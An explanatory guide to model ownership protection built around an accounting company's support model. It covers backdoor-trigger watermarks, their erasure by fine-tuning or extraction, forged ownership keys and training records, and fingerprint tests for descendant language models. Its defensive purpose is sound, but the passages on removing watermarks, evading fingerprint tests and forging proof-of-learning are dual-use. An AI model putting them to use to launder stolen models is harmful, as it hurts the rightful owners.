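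Their explanation treats training as a ball rolling downhill in a landscape where height is error. The original training brings the ball to the bottom of a valley, where the model handles both the photographs and the triggers. Further training pushes it up the side. If it is still in the same valley, training on the original data moves it back towards the bottom, and the model recovers its trigger answers. After further training at higher learning rates, the recovery was less reliable, and accuracy on the triggers often swung up and down. Accuracy recovered least on triggers with added text, and for some of them it fell.

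An owner could use this method on a suspect model only with access to its weights or to a service that lets customers fine-tune it. The researchers suggest that an impartial party could do the retraining. That party should also retrain an unrelated model in the same way, to check that the triggers don't appear there too.

If the accounting company deletes tickets after 12 months, it may not be able to use the method at all, because it no longer has the data on which it first trained the watermark. The company's own model is easier to repair because the engineers can train it on the triggers again.

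The researchers also tried to prevent the loss by adding one batch of original photographs after every two batches of new ones. In the convolutional network, this helped preserve watermarks with noisy and unrelated triggers, and it helped entangled watermarks most. It didn't help in the vision transformer, and sometimes the watermark faded faster. Even if the company already mixes in old tickets to prevent forgetting, it should test whether this preserves the watermark in its own model before relying on it.

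Ngo and colleagues propose that customers who fine-tune their own copies of the model return them every few days or weeks so that the owner can strengthen the watermark. This keeps the triggers secret from customers, but it works only with those who cooperate.

### A guarantee that expires

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee that a watermark will survive some further training. Its method, GuardVLA, is for models that control robots. A robot that moved strangely when it saw a trigger could hurt someone, so the watermark has no effect in normal use. The owner embeds it by hiding a six-bit message in the camera images used for training. To check a suspect model, an examiner replaces two of its components with specially trained ones, which output the probability that the model carries the watermark.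 This requires access to the connections between components, but not to all the weights.

In the main tests, watermarked models scored at least 99.7% and others at most 0.6%. The watermarked models' scores stayed near 100% after training on other tasks and after an attack aimed directly at the detector. That attack reduced the robot's success rate from 96.8% to 86.6%.

The guarantee has two parts. The first limits how far the weights can move. In plain gradient descent, each training step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the error. If the gradient's size never exceeds G, a step with learning rate η moves the weights by at most G × η. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The total distance is then at most

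G × S.

The second part limits how much the detector's score can change. Let Δ be the gap between the average scores of watermarked and unwatermarked models, and L the most the score can change for each unit of distance. If the weights move less than Δ/(2L), at least half the gap remains. The guarantee therefore holds as long as

G × S < Δ/(2L).

Suppose G = 1, the learning rate is always 0.00001 and the tolerated drift, Δ/(2L), is 0.5. Each step uses up at most 0.00001 of the 0.5, so the guarantee lasts

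0.5 / 0.00001 = 50,000 steps.

If each Monday run takes 500 steps, the guarantee expires after 100 weekly updates, and the accounting company has already made 104. For a company that ran 500 steps every five hours, it would expire in three weeks.

With a constant learning rate, S grows without limit as training continues, so any guarantee of this form eventually stops applying, however much drift it tolerates. The owner could keep S finite by halving the learning rate every week, but after 20 weeks the rate would be about a million times lower and the model would learn almost nothing.

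The watermark may last much longer, because the bound assumes that every step moves the weights in the same direction, whereas many real steps partly cancel out. The owner has both the marked and current weights, so it can measure the actual distance between them instead of relying on G × S.

Even the measured distance is hard to interpret, because the proof gives no value for L, and L is difficult to estimate for a large network. The proof also assumes that the detection threshold lies within the remaining gap and that nobody trains the model to defeat the detector.

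Developers usually train language models with Adam, a method that rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. For the support model's 14 billion weights, one step could then cover a distance of up to about

0.00001 × √(14 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2,

more than twice the tolerated drift in the example. The guarantee could therefore expire on the first step. Running the detector after each update is more informative than calculating the bound. If the watermark has weakened, the engineers can embed it again, after which the distance starts from zero.

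### Marking copies made from answers

A copier who trains a substitute on the model's answers probably never asks a trigger question, so the substitute isn't trained to give the chosen answer. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that an image network processed abstract triggers with different neurons from those it used for ordinary pictures, so copying its ordinary behaviour doesn't copy its responses to the triggers. Extraction removed the watermark from every type of model that Poursiami and colleagues tested, including the neural networks. According to Ngo and colleagues, retraining the substitute on the original data doesn't restore the watermark, because the substitute has settled in a different valley of the loss landscape.

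Yang and colleagues build triggers from reduced pictures of four ordinary classes, so that any model that copies the main task also learns the watermark. They also train a practice copy and keep only the triggers that work on it. Any owner could train such a copy to find out which triggers are likely to survive.

*Class-feature Watermark*, by Xiao, Ye and colleagues, also examines what happens if the copier then tries to remove the watermark. Many earlier methods alter an ordinary picture slightly and give it a different label, which forces the model to learn a boundary between two nearly identical inputs. The paper's removal attack disturbs these boundaries. It reduced the success rate of entangled watermarks from 99.88% to 8.75% while lowering accuracy by about half a percentage point.

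Their own watermark avoids these boundaries by using a whole invented class. The owner gives examples of several unrelated things the same label. In the support model, recipes, football reports and song lyrics might all be labelled "pensions". A model without the watermark would be unlikely to group them. The owner then fine-tunes the model to keep the members of this class close together and to process them with features that real tasks also use. The shared features are meant to make a substitute learn the class too.

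To check a suspect model, the owner measures the percentage of the invented class's members that receive either the chosen label or a second label they tend to move to after a removal attempt. The table shows this percentage for substitute models built with two extraction methods, before and after the removal attempt. The queries used for copying included nothing from the invented class.

| Data | Model without the watermark | Substitutes | Substitutes after the removal attack |
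|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 12% | 88–94% | 75–79% |
| CIFAR-20 photographs | 7% | 81–85% | 65–71% |
| Imagenette photographs | 11% | 83–87% | 73–77% |
| DBPedia text | 15% | 94–97% | 81–89% |
| Spoken commands | 9% | 94–95% | 79–82% |

The paper's summary gives 70.15% as the minimum after the attack, but its results include 64.67% for one of the CIFAR-20 substitutes, which is still far above the 7% for a model without the watermark. Accuracy on the main task fell by less than half a percentage point, except on Imagenette, where it fell by 2.7 points.

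The owner should fix both labels in advance and register them with the secret. If an examiner chooses the second label after seeing the answers, even an unrelated model can score higher than it should.

The DBPedia test, in which the model sorts text into categories, is the closest to the support model's ticket sorting. These results don't show whether the method works for a model that writes replies, or whether the invented class survives two years of updates. The company should at least keep the same invented class from week to week, because a substitute trained on ten versions' answers would otherwise learn parts of ten watermarks, perhaps none well enough for the company to detect.

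### Forged claims of ownership

A thief can also claim to be the owner. The easiest way is to ask the model 50 unusual questions, write down its answers and present them as a watermark, since all 50 will match the model's answers. A dated record defeats this, because the thief can't show that the questions and answers existed before the owner released the model.

The same record protects innocent companies from a dishonest owner. Someone who can already query a rival's model could keep generating new keys until one reached 12 matches by chance. This would take about 310 keys on average, while reaching 20 matches would take about 42 million. An examiner should therefore accept a key only if it was registered before the suspect model became available and the agreed program generated both the questions and the answers from it.

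Weight patterns are open to a subtler forgery. A thief invents some bits, leaves the model alone and gradually adjusts the table of random numbers until the totals produce those bits. Yao, Song and Jin, in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, designed a watermark called NeuralMark to prevent this:

1. The owner generates a random table, which is the secret key, and computes a 256-bit hash of it. The hash is the watermark.
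2. The program repeats the hash along the list of weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. It does this four times, which leaves about one weight in 16.
3. It averages the remaining weights in groups, and training adjusts the model until the averages and the table reproduce the hash.
4. To check a suspect, an examiner computes the hash of the table again, selects the weights in the same way and counts the matching bits.

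If a forger changes the table even slightly, about half the bits of the hash change, and so does the choice of weights. The forger can't improve a fake key gradually because each change restarts the search.

Yao and colleagues require a match of at least 88.29%, which means 227 of the 256 bits. They calculate that a forged key has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance (about 3 in 10³⁹) of matching that many.

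In the researchers' tests, forged keys for NeuralMark matched 49% of the bits, about what chance predicts, while forged keys for two older methods matched 100%. The comparison is uneven because they optimised the forgeries against the older methods but tried only ten random ones against NeuralMark, where they considered optimisation infeasible. The argument about the hash is sound, but the experiment doesn't test the best possible attack.

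They also tried to overwrite the watermark with a new one. Even when they gave the new pattern 1,000 times the normal weight in training, all the original bits survived, compared with 50% to 59% for three older methods. At ten times the normal learning rate, the match fell to 92%, still above the threshold, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. At 100 times the normal rate, the watermark was gone, but accuracy fell from about 94% to 75%.

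Ordinary fine-tuning on a different image dataset left every bit of the watermark intact, although the main version of this test changed only the watermarked layers and the final classifier. Setting randomly chosen weights to zero had little effect on the watermark. The team also embedded it in two small GPT-2 language models with almost no loss of quality, but reported attacks only on image networks.

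If a thief adds a new watermark but fails to remove the original, an examiner can detect both in the stolen model. Yao and colleagues argue that the owner can still be identified, because only the owner can produce a version with just their own watermark. The accounting company can support this with its chain of signed checkpoints, which shows when each version existed. The argument relies on a verifier whom both sides trust.

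### A routine for every update

The company could use a weight pattern for cases in which an expert can inspect the suspect's weights, and triggers or an invented class for cases in which only the answers are available. It should then treat the watermark as part of each release:

1. Test the new version before deployment. Send it all the triggers, read the weight pattern and record the size of the totals. A separate account should run this test, so that engineers who work on the training data never see the key.
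2. Embed the watermark again if the result falls below a set threshold, such as 40 of 50 triggers. The threshold has to be well above the number needed in court, because a thief will probably train the copy further. If that training erased half the remembered triggers, a copy that started at 40 matches would still give about 22. One that started at 25 would give about 15.
3. Repeat the normal accuracy tests after embedding, since the extra training can also make the model forget real skills.
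4. Register the version with a dated third party before release. The record should contain a hash of the checkpoint and a hash of the secret, including the program that generates the triggers and the rule for counting a match.
5. Keep the old keys and records for as long as an old checkpoint has any value to a thief.

The company should normally register the same key with each version instead of choosing a new one every week. Poursiami and colleagues found that embedding a second set of triggers can weaken the first. Using fewer keys also reduces the chance of a false match. A new key makes sense if someone leaks the old one or the company has to reveal it in a dispute.

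Every few months, the engineers should also simulate a theft. They can fine-tune a copy of the model on unrelated tickets, train another model on its answers, and test both for the watermark. For a model that changes every five hours, software has to run the weekly steps and stop any release that falls below the threshold.

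## Testing whether a suspect model descends from yours

A competitor's new support assistant makes the same odd mistakes about a tax form as the accounting company's own. The shared mistakes are a reason to run a test, but both models may have learned them from the same out-of-date web page. If the company never embedded a watermark, or the competitor's training has erased it, the company has to rely on a fingerprint, the traits that a copy inherits from its original.

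The choice of test depends on how much of the competitor's model the company can examine.

| What the company can examine | What it compares | When it can do this |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in the two files | The competitor has published its weights, or a court has ordered an inspection |
| Internal activations | The values each model computes between question and answer | An expert can run the competitor's weights |
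| Output probabilities | Each model's ranking of possible next tokens | The competitor's API returns the rankings |
| Text only | The answers | Anyone can open a customer account |

### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest test treats each weight file as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ² ).

Identical files score 1, while unrelated files score close to 0 because the positive and negative products largely cancel out. Two models trained on the same data also score close to 0 if they started from different random weights, since training can store the same skill in different neurons.

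Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared models this way and got an average score of 0.034 for 588 unrelated pairs and 0.906 for 84 related pairs. The score falls as a copy is trained further. Descendants of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.998 after 5 million further tokens, 0.93 after 13 billion and 0.53 after 500 billion.

A thief who fine-tunes the support model is unlikely to get that far. If the company's 40,000 weekly tickets contain 500 tokens each, two years of updates come to about 2 billion tokens. A Llama descendant trained on 1.8 billion further tokens still scored 0.9996.

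Rearranging the weights is an easier way to defeat the test. A thief can swap two neurons along with all their connections, which reorders the weights without changing the model's answers. When Tang and colleagues thoroughly shuffled a Llama model this way, its similarity to the original fell to 0.04. A variant of the test, which compares combinations of weights that shuffling can't change, still gave a score of 1.00. Both versions do badly if the thief shrinks the network by removing whole parts of it.

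### A trace of the random starting weights

Before training, software fills a new model with random weights, using a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same weights. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that these weights already give a model preferences, and that a trace of those preferences survives training.

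Researchers fed random tokens to untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One small network predicted its most frequent token 58.5 times as often as expected by chance. In a network with 1.2 billion weights, the top token made up as much as 10% of predictions, and changing the seed changed which token it was. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style network, where the top token made up less than 0.1% of predictions.

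The preference arises because layers treat positive and negative numbers differently. For example, ReLU, a common function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Two unrelated random inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0. After ReLU, neither input has negative numbers to cancel the positive ones, so their expected similarity rises to 1/π, or about 0.32. The layer's random weights then turn this shared part into a direction specific to the seed.

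Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, strengthens the effect. At the start of training it roughly averages over the tokens, which preserves what they share and cancels much of the rest. For a text of T tokens, the similarity after one ReLU layer and one averaging step is

T / (T + π − 1),

or about 0.98 for 128 tokens. These formulas apply to simplified layers, but the similarity also rose in a complete untrained network of 12 layers, to 0.46.

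The test looks for the same direction in two trained models:

1. Feed both models the same random inputs and record the values in the last layer before they become token probabilities.
2. Average each position's values over all inputs, and list the positions with the highest averages in each model. Keep the positions that appear on both lists.
3. At each of these positions, check whether the inputs that produce high values in one model also do so in the other. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of input pairs that the models rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If they agree on 52% of pairs and disagree on 48%, tau is 0.04.
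4. Do the same with two tables of random numbers, which stand in for unrelated models.
5. Count the models as related if their taus are higher than those of the random tables, with a probability below 1% that the difference is due to chance. This probability is the p-value.

#### Whether the test only detects shared data

Li and colleagues trained four small models on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. Each trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values of 0.003 or less. None matched another model's starting weights, although one p-value was as low as 0.035.

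In a more demanding control, they then took a base model they had trained on web text and trained it further on either children's stories or computer code. They did the same to a model from a different seed. If the test responded to shared data, it would match both models with the base.

| Further training | p-value for the base's descendant | p-value for the unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.90 |
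| Computer code | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ | 0.83 |

The test matched only the true descendants. After the training on code, REEF, an older method that compares activations, gave the true descendant a lower similarity (0.557) than the unrelated model (0.580).

#### Descendants of Llama 2

Li and colleagues also tested five published models that other developers had made by training Llama 2 7B further.

| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | p-value |
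|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 2 × 10⁻³ |

All five pass, but the evidence is much weaker for the last two, and CodeLlama's p-value is below the limit by only a factor of five. The paper is also inconsistent about the fourth model, which its text describes as Chinese-LLaMA-2 with 13 billion tokens.

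The table contains only true descendants, so it doesn't show how often the test would wrongly match two unrelated models of this size. The controls for false matches used small models. Li and colleagues warn against interpreting the size of extremely small p-values, and treat everything below about 10⁻²⁰ as equally decisive.

Even a perfect result would be of limited use to the accounting company, because its engineers started from an open-weights model and the seed belongs to that model's developer. If the competitor legally downloaded the same model, the competitor's assistant carries the same trace. The test suits a developer that trained its own model from scratch and never published the weights.

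### How a model changes a question from layer to layer

Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, also uses internal activations. A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, and each layer changes the list. If h is the list before a layer and d is the change, TrFP records three quantities:

- the size of the change relative to the list, ‖d‖/‖h‖;
- how much this ratio differs from the previous layer's;
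- how far the list has moved from where it started.

For example, if a list has length 10 and a layer changes it by 2, the ratio is 0.2. If the next layer's ratio is 0.3, the difference is 0.1. Shuffling neurons doesn't change these lengths. TrFP takes the measurements for 200 secret prompts, adjusts them for scale and for each layer's average, and computes the cosine similarity between the two models' results.

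In a test of 98 related and 672 unrelated model pairs, the related pairs scored an average of 0.887 and the unrelated pairs 0.248. A threshold of 0.5 classified every pair correctly. REEF misclassified all 672 unrelated pairs as related at the same threshold.

Tang and colleagues found two reasons for REEF's failure. First, its similarity measure gives falsely high scores when there are few prompts and each produces thousands of numbers. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers per prompt, two tables of independent random numbers scored 0.976, which a correction reduced to 0.001. Second, training makes unrelated models represent text in similar ways. Even after the correction, seven unrelated language models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another. The same networks averaged only 0.46 with random weights.

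TrFP made no errors in 672 comparisons, but a method with a false-positive rate of about 0.4% could also produce that result if the comparisons were independent. They weren't, because all the models came from seven families, so the uncertainty is larger.

The method recognises descendants so reliably that it can be a problem for a company that started from a public model. Six models trained further from Llama 2 7B, one of them on 700 billion tokens, all scored above 0.999 against the original. The support model and a competitor's legal fine-tune of the same public model would probably both score about as high against that public model.

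The owner has to keep the test prompts secret. When the researchers trained a copy to evade the test, its score fell towards −1 on the prompts used in that training but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's prompts.

### Shared data can look like shared weights

A company that can see a competing model's output probabilities but not its weights can compare that model with its own by their most likely next tokens. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) used this approach in *TokenPrint*. They gave each model 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Australia is", and listed its 20 most likely next tokens for each one. The score for a prompt is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists share 13 tokens, they contain 27 different tokens in all, so the score is 13/27, or about 0.48.

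Wu and colleagues took their main measurements two layers before the end of the model, which requires access to activations. Measuring the final output worked slightly better, and even a list of five tokens was useful.

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Average score | After correcting for shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
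| Fine-tuned descendant and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| No known relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Separately trained models that shared no weights scored higher than models that had inherited their weights. The separately trained models came from the Pythia family, whose members differ in size but learned from the same text in the same order. A model ranks possible next tokens by what usually followed similar words in its training data, so two models that read the same text learn similar rankings. Heavy fine-tuning changes those rankings, even though the model keeps most of what it inherited.

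The explanation also fits models from other developers. GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT were trained on the same text as Pythia, and after the vocabulary correction their final outputs scored 0.43 and 0.35 against Pythia's, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. Cerebras-GPT comes from a different organisation and uses a different tokenizer.

The ranking in the table is tentative because it rests on only three pairs of each kind, and the correction narrows the gap to 0.02. The three descendants had also been retrained unusually heavily to imitate DeepSeek's R1, and their scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.57. Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 0.81, far above any of the Pythia pairs. A score around 0.45 is therefore ambiguous, but a score of 0.8 would be hard to explain by shared data alone.

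The accounting company and its competitor have probably both trained on the same official tax guidance. They may also share tickets, if customers who switched products pasted in their old conversations. Before relying on output similarity, the company should train a control model from a different public starting point on the shared material it knows about. If the control scores as high on similarity as the competitor's assistant, the similarity is not evidence of copying.

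### A test that needs only a customer account

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, so that differences in wording don't matter. It picks 40 questions from a pool of 3,000, all of which the owner's model consistently gets wrong. It prefers those on which the model is confident and an unrelated model answers differently. As with copied homework, shared mistakes are better evidence than shared right answers, because pupils working independently would rarely make the same 40 mistakes.

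The examiner asks the suspect model each question four times, with the four answer options in a different order each time, for a total of 160 queries. The score is the share of replies that match those of the owner's model. On 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, Stemma caught 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. The best of four older methods caught about 19%. Zhang and colleagues assumed that nobody had trained the suspect to evade the test, but a thief who knew the question set might do so.

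Stemma could help with the common-ancestor problem. The company could write its own payroll questions and keep only those that the public model and the support model answer differently. The support model's mistakes on those questions would come from the private training, so a competitor that started from the same public model would have no particular reason to share them. Nobody appears to have tested this use of Stemma. The company would also need a new set of questions every few months, because weekly updates correct old mistakes.

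### Screening a thousand models

If the company tests 1,000 innocent models with a 1% false-positive rate, it will flag about

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

of them. With one stolen copy among them, Stemma would find it 87.8% of the time, but only about 8% of the flagged models would be copies.

A stricter threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed copies. Zhang and colleagues give no results for false-accusation rates below 1%, and 672 unrelated pairs are too few to measure a rate of 0.1%. The table below, which covers 1,000 innocent models and 10 copies, therefore assumes that the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. Its first row matches Stemma's result.

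| False-positive rate | Innocent models flagged | Chance of flagging at least one | Copies found | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% | 4.1 | 5.9 |

The threshold in the middle row would flag nine fewer innocent developers but miss about two more copies. Going to 0.01% would miss more than half of the copies. It makes sense to use the loose threshold for an internal list, and to run a different test on the 10 or 20 models on it.

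A second test helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two tests that compare the models' answers can both falsely indicate copying when the models only share training data, so the second test should examine weights or activations if possible.

The same test result is much stronger evidence against a model that the company already had reason to suspect. The test is 87.8 times as likely to flag a copied model as one that wasn't copied. If an engineer left for the competitor with a memory stick, the company might put the chance of theft at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before running the test. A positive result would raise the odds to about 22 to 1, or a 96% chance. This calculation is valid only if the 1% error rate applies to the competitor's model, which it may not if both companies started from the same public model.

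### Copies made from answers

A competitor can distill the support model by training a different model on its answers, without ever having its weights. A test of weight descent should then correctly come out negative, but that result doesn't rule out distillation.

Published results on "distilled" models can be misleading. DeepSeek made its R1 distillations by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, so they inherited weights from Qwen and Llama and none from R1. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) compares models by how their activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. An R1 distillation built on Llama scored 0.53 to 0.63 against most other Llama descendants, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. The test detected the model's Llama ancestry, but this is no evidence that the method could identify R1 as the teacher.

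Wu and colleagues looked for signs of the teacher, R1, in the first token of each model's answers. They compared these tokens with those of DeepSeek-V3, a model closely related to R1, on the same 250 prompts. The Llama-based student matched DeepSeek-V3 79% of the time, compared with 69% for Llama itself. But some models that weren't distilled from R1 matched it 85% or 86% of the time, and the students as a group didn't stand out. A difference of ten points is a useful clue if the owner knows the student's starting model, but it is weak evidence by itself.

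The company may still have other evidence of extraction:

- records of linked accounts that asked a very large number of questions;
- a watermark designed to carry over to substitutes;
- answers that make sense only for the company's own product;
- the competitor's training data and invoices, if a court orders their disclosure.

In an example of the third kind, if the competitor's assistant tells users to open a menu that exists only in the accounting company's software, the competitor very probably trained on text about that software. That text could have come from a public help page or from conversations that customers sold, so mentioning the menu doesn't prove that the competitor queried the company's model.

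### Finding the version that a thief took

Because the support model has changed 104 times, the company can test which version a suspect model came from, not just whether the two are related. With access to the suspect's weights, the company can measure their distance from the public model and from each private version it has kept. A stolen copy should be closest to the version the thief took, while a competitor's own fine-tune should be closest to the public model.

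Suppose each weekly update moves the weights by a distance of 1, in a direction perpendicular to all earlier updates. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distances add up, so 40 updates produce a squared distance of 40. Suppose also that the first fine-tuning on old tickets contributed a squared distance of 30. One suspect is a copy of the week-80 version that the thief trained further, adding a squared distance of 20. The other is an honest fine-tune of the public model, whose training added 40.

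| Compared with | Squared distance of the stolen copy | Squared distance of the honest fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 130 | 40 |
| First private release | 100 | 70 |
| Week 40 | 60 | 110 |
| Week 80 | 20 | 150 |
| Week 104 | 44 | 174 |

The distances to the stolen copy fall until week 80 and then rise, while those to the honest fine-tune only rise. This pattern would be much stronger evidence than a single high similarity, because a common public ancestor can't explain it. It could also show that the theft took place between the week-80 update and the next one, so the company would know whose access records to check.

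This is a geometric argument, and none of the studies above tested it on a long series of versions. Real updates partly repeat or undo one another, so the curve would be less regular. The examiner would first have to reverse any shuffling of neurons.

The method depends on the company keeping a record of old versions, which conflicts with the advice to delete most checkpoints. A compromise is to store a secret sample of a million weights from each version. At two bytes per weight, that is 2 MB a week, or about 210 MB for all 105 versions, and a thief couldn't run a model from these samples. TrFP's fingerprint is smaller, at about 77 KB for Llama 2 7B (19,200 numbers, from three measurements at each of 32 layers for 200 prompts). But it barely changes over 700 billion tokens of training, so it probably can't distinguish one week's version from the next.

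Comparing a suspect with many versions raises the risk of a false match, just as trying many watermark keys does. The company should therefore report every comparison, including those that found no match. Successive versions are so similar that nobody can calculate the exact risk without testing unrelated models against the same series.

### Records that show how the owner trained the model

A competitor can respond to a close match by claiming that the accounting company copied its model. Proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, is meant to settle such disputes. During training, the owner saves snapshots of the weights along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier later picks a snapshot, repeats the training from there and checks that the result is close to the next snapshot. The two may not match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

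Replaying training is expensive. *Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks* (Deng, 2026) says that verification can approach the full cost of training. Repeating all 104 weekly updates would cost the accounting company $52,000, while repeating five chosen at random would cost $2,500. If a forger had faked 20 of the updates, five random checks would have about a two-thirds chance of including at least one fake.

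The verifier also needs the original data, so nobody can replay the training from weeks whose tickets the company has deleted. The company can still show the hashes of the checkpoints from those weeks, but a hash proves only that a file existed, not how it was made.

Other researchers have published ways to forge these records. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) describes how an attacker can start from a finished model and invent a training history for it. The attacker creates intermediate snapshots and slightly alters the training data so that each replayed step ends within the permitted distance. This can take less computation than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) describes further attacks, including some on verifiers that replay only the largest steps to save computation.

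The dated hashes that the company registers with each release make such forgeries much less useful, because a thief who invents a history in 2027 can't register its hashes with a 2025 date. The verifier should choose the weeks at random and compare the snapshots with the registered hashes before replaying anything.

Deng's alternative, PoLO, places a chain of watermarks in the model during training, so a verifier can check the chain instead of repeating the training. He reports that the watermarks are detected with 99% accuracy and that verification takes 1.5% to 10% as much work as the older method. But like any training record, PoLO's chain can show only how the owner's model was trained, so the company still needs a separate comparison to link the competitor's model to its own.

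### From an inquiry to a lawsuit

A company needs little evidence to open an internal inquiry because the inquiry does almost no harm to an innocent competitor. Either one positive screening result or the shared mistakes about the tax form is enough. The company can then check its access logs, look for linked accounts, save the suspect model's current answers and run a different kind of test.

An accusation can damage a competitor's business even if it later proves false. Zhang and colleagues say that Stemma shouldn't be the only basis for attribution or enforcement, and Wu and colleagues say that their scores alone don't prove how someone trained a model. Before accusing anyone, the company should fix the test's questions and threshold before running it, get results that its control models don't reproduce, and have at least one piece of evidence from outside the model. It should also show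 the competitor the results privately, since the competitor may have a licence or may be able to show its own training records.

The accusation should go no further than the evidence.

| Result | Innocent explanation to rule out | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| One positive screen, or a few shared mistakes | Chance, or the same public sources | An inquiry |
| High similarity in activations or a match on the starting seed | The same public ancestor | An inquiry, or an accusation if the owner never released the original weights |
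| Many shared mistakes that come from private training, plus records of suspicious accounts | Conversations bought from customers | An accusation of extraction, but not of weight theft |
| Weights closest to one private version, with dated records of that version | A licensed or authorised copy | A lawsuit |

The company may have to sue to get the last result, because a competitor that keeps its weights private is unlikely to hand them over voluntarily. In the US, the lawyers need a reasonable factual basis when they file the claim, and can then ask the court to order an inspection. A suspicious download by a departing engineer and a positive text test that controls for the public ancestor would together be a much better basis than either alone.

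To win an ordinary civil case, the company must show that its claim is more likely true than not. The court may also ask whether other experts have tested the method and how often it is wrong, so a published method with a measured error rate is better than one the company invented for the case. Even a perfect match doesn't show who took the file or for whom. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed because there wasn't enough proof of whom he was acting for.
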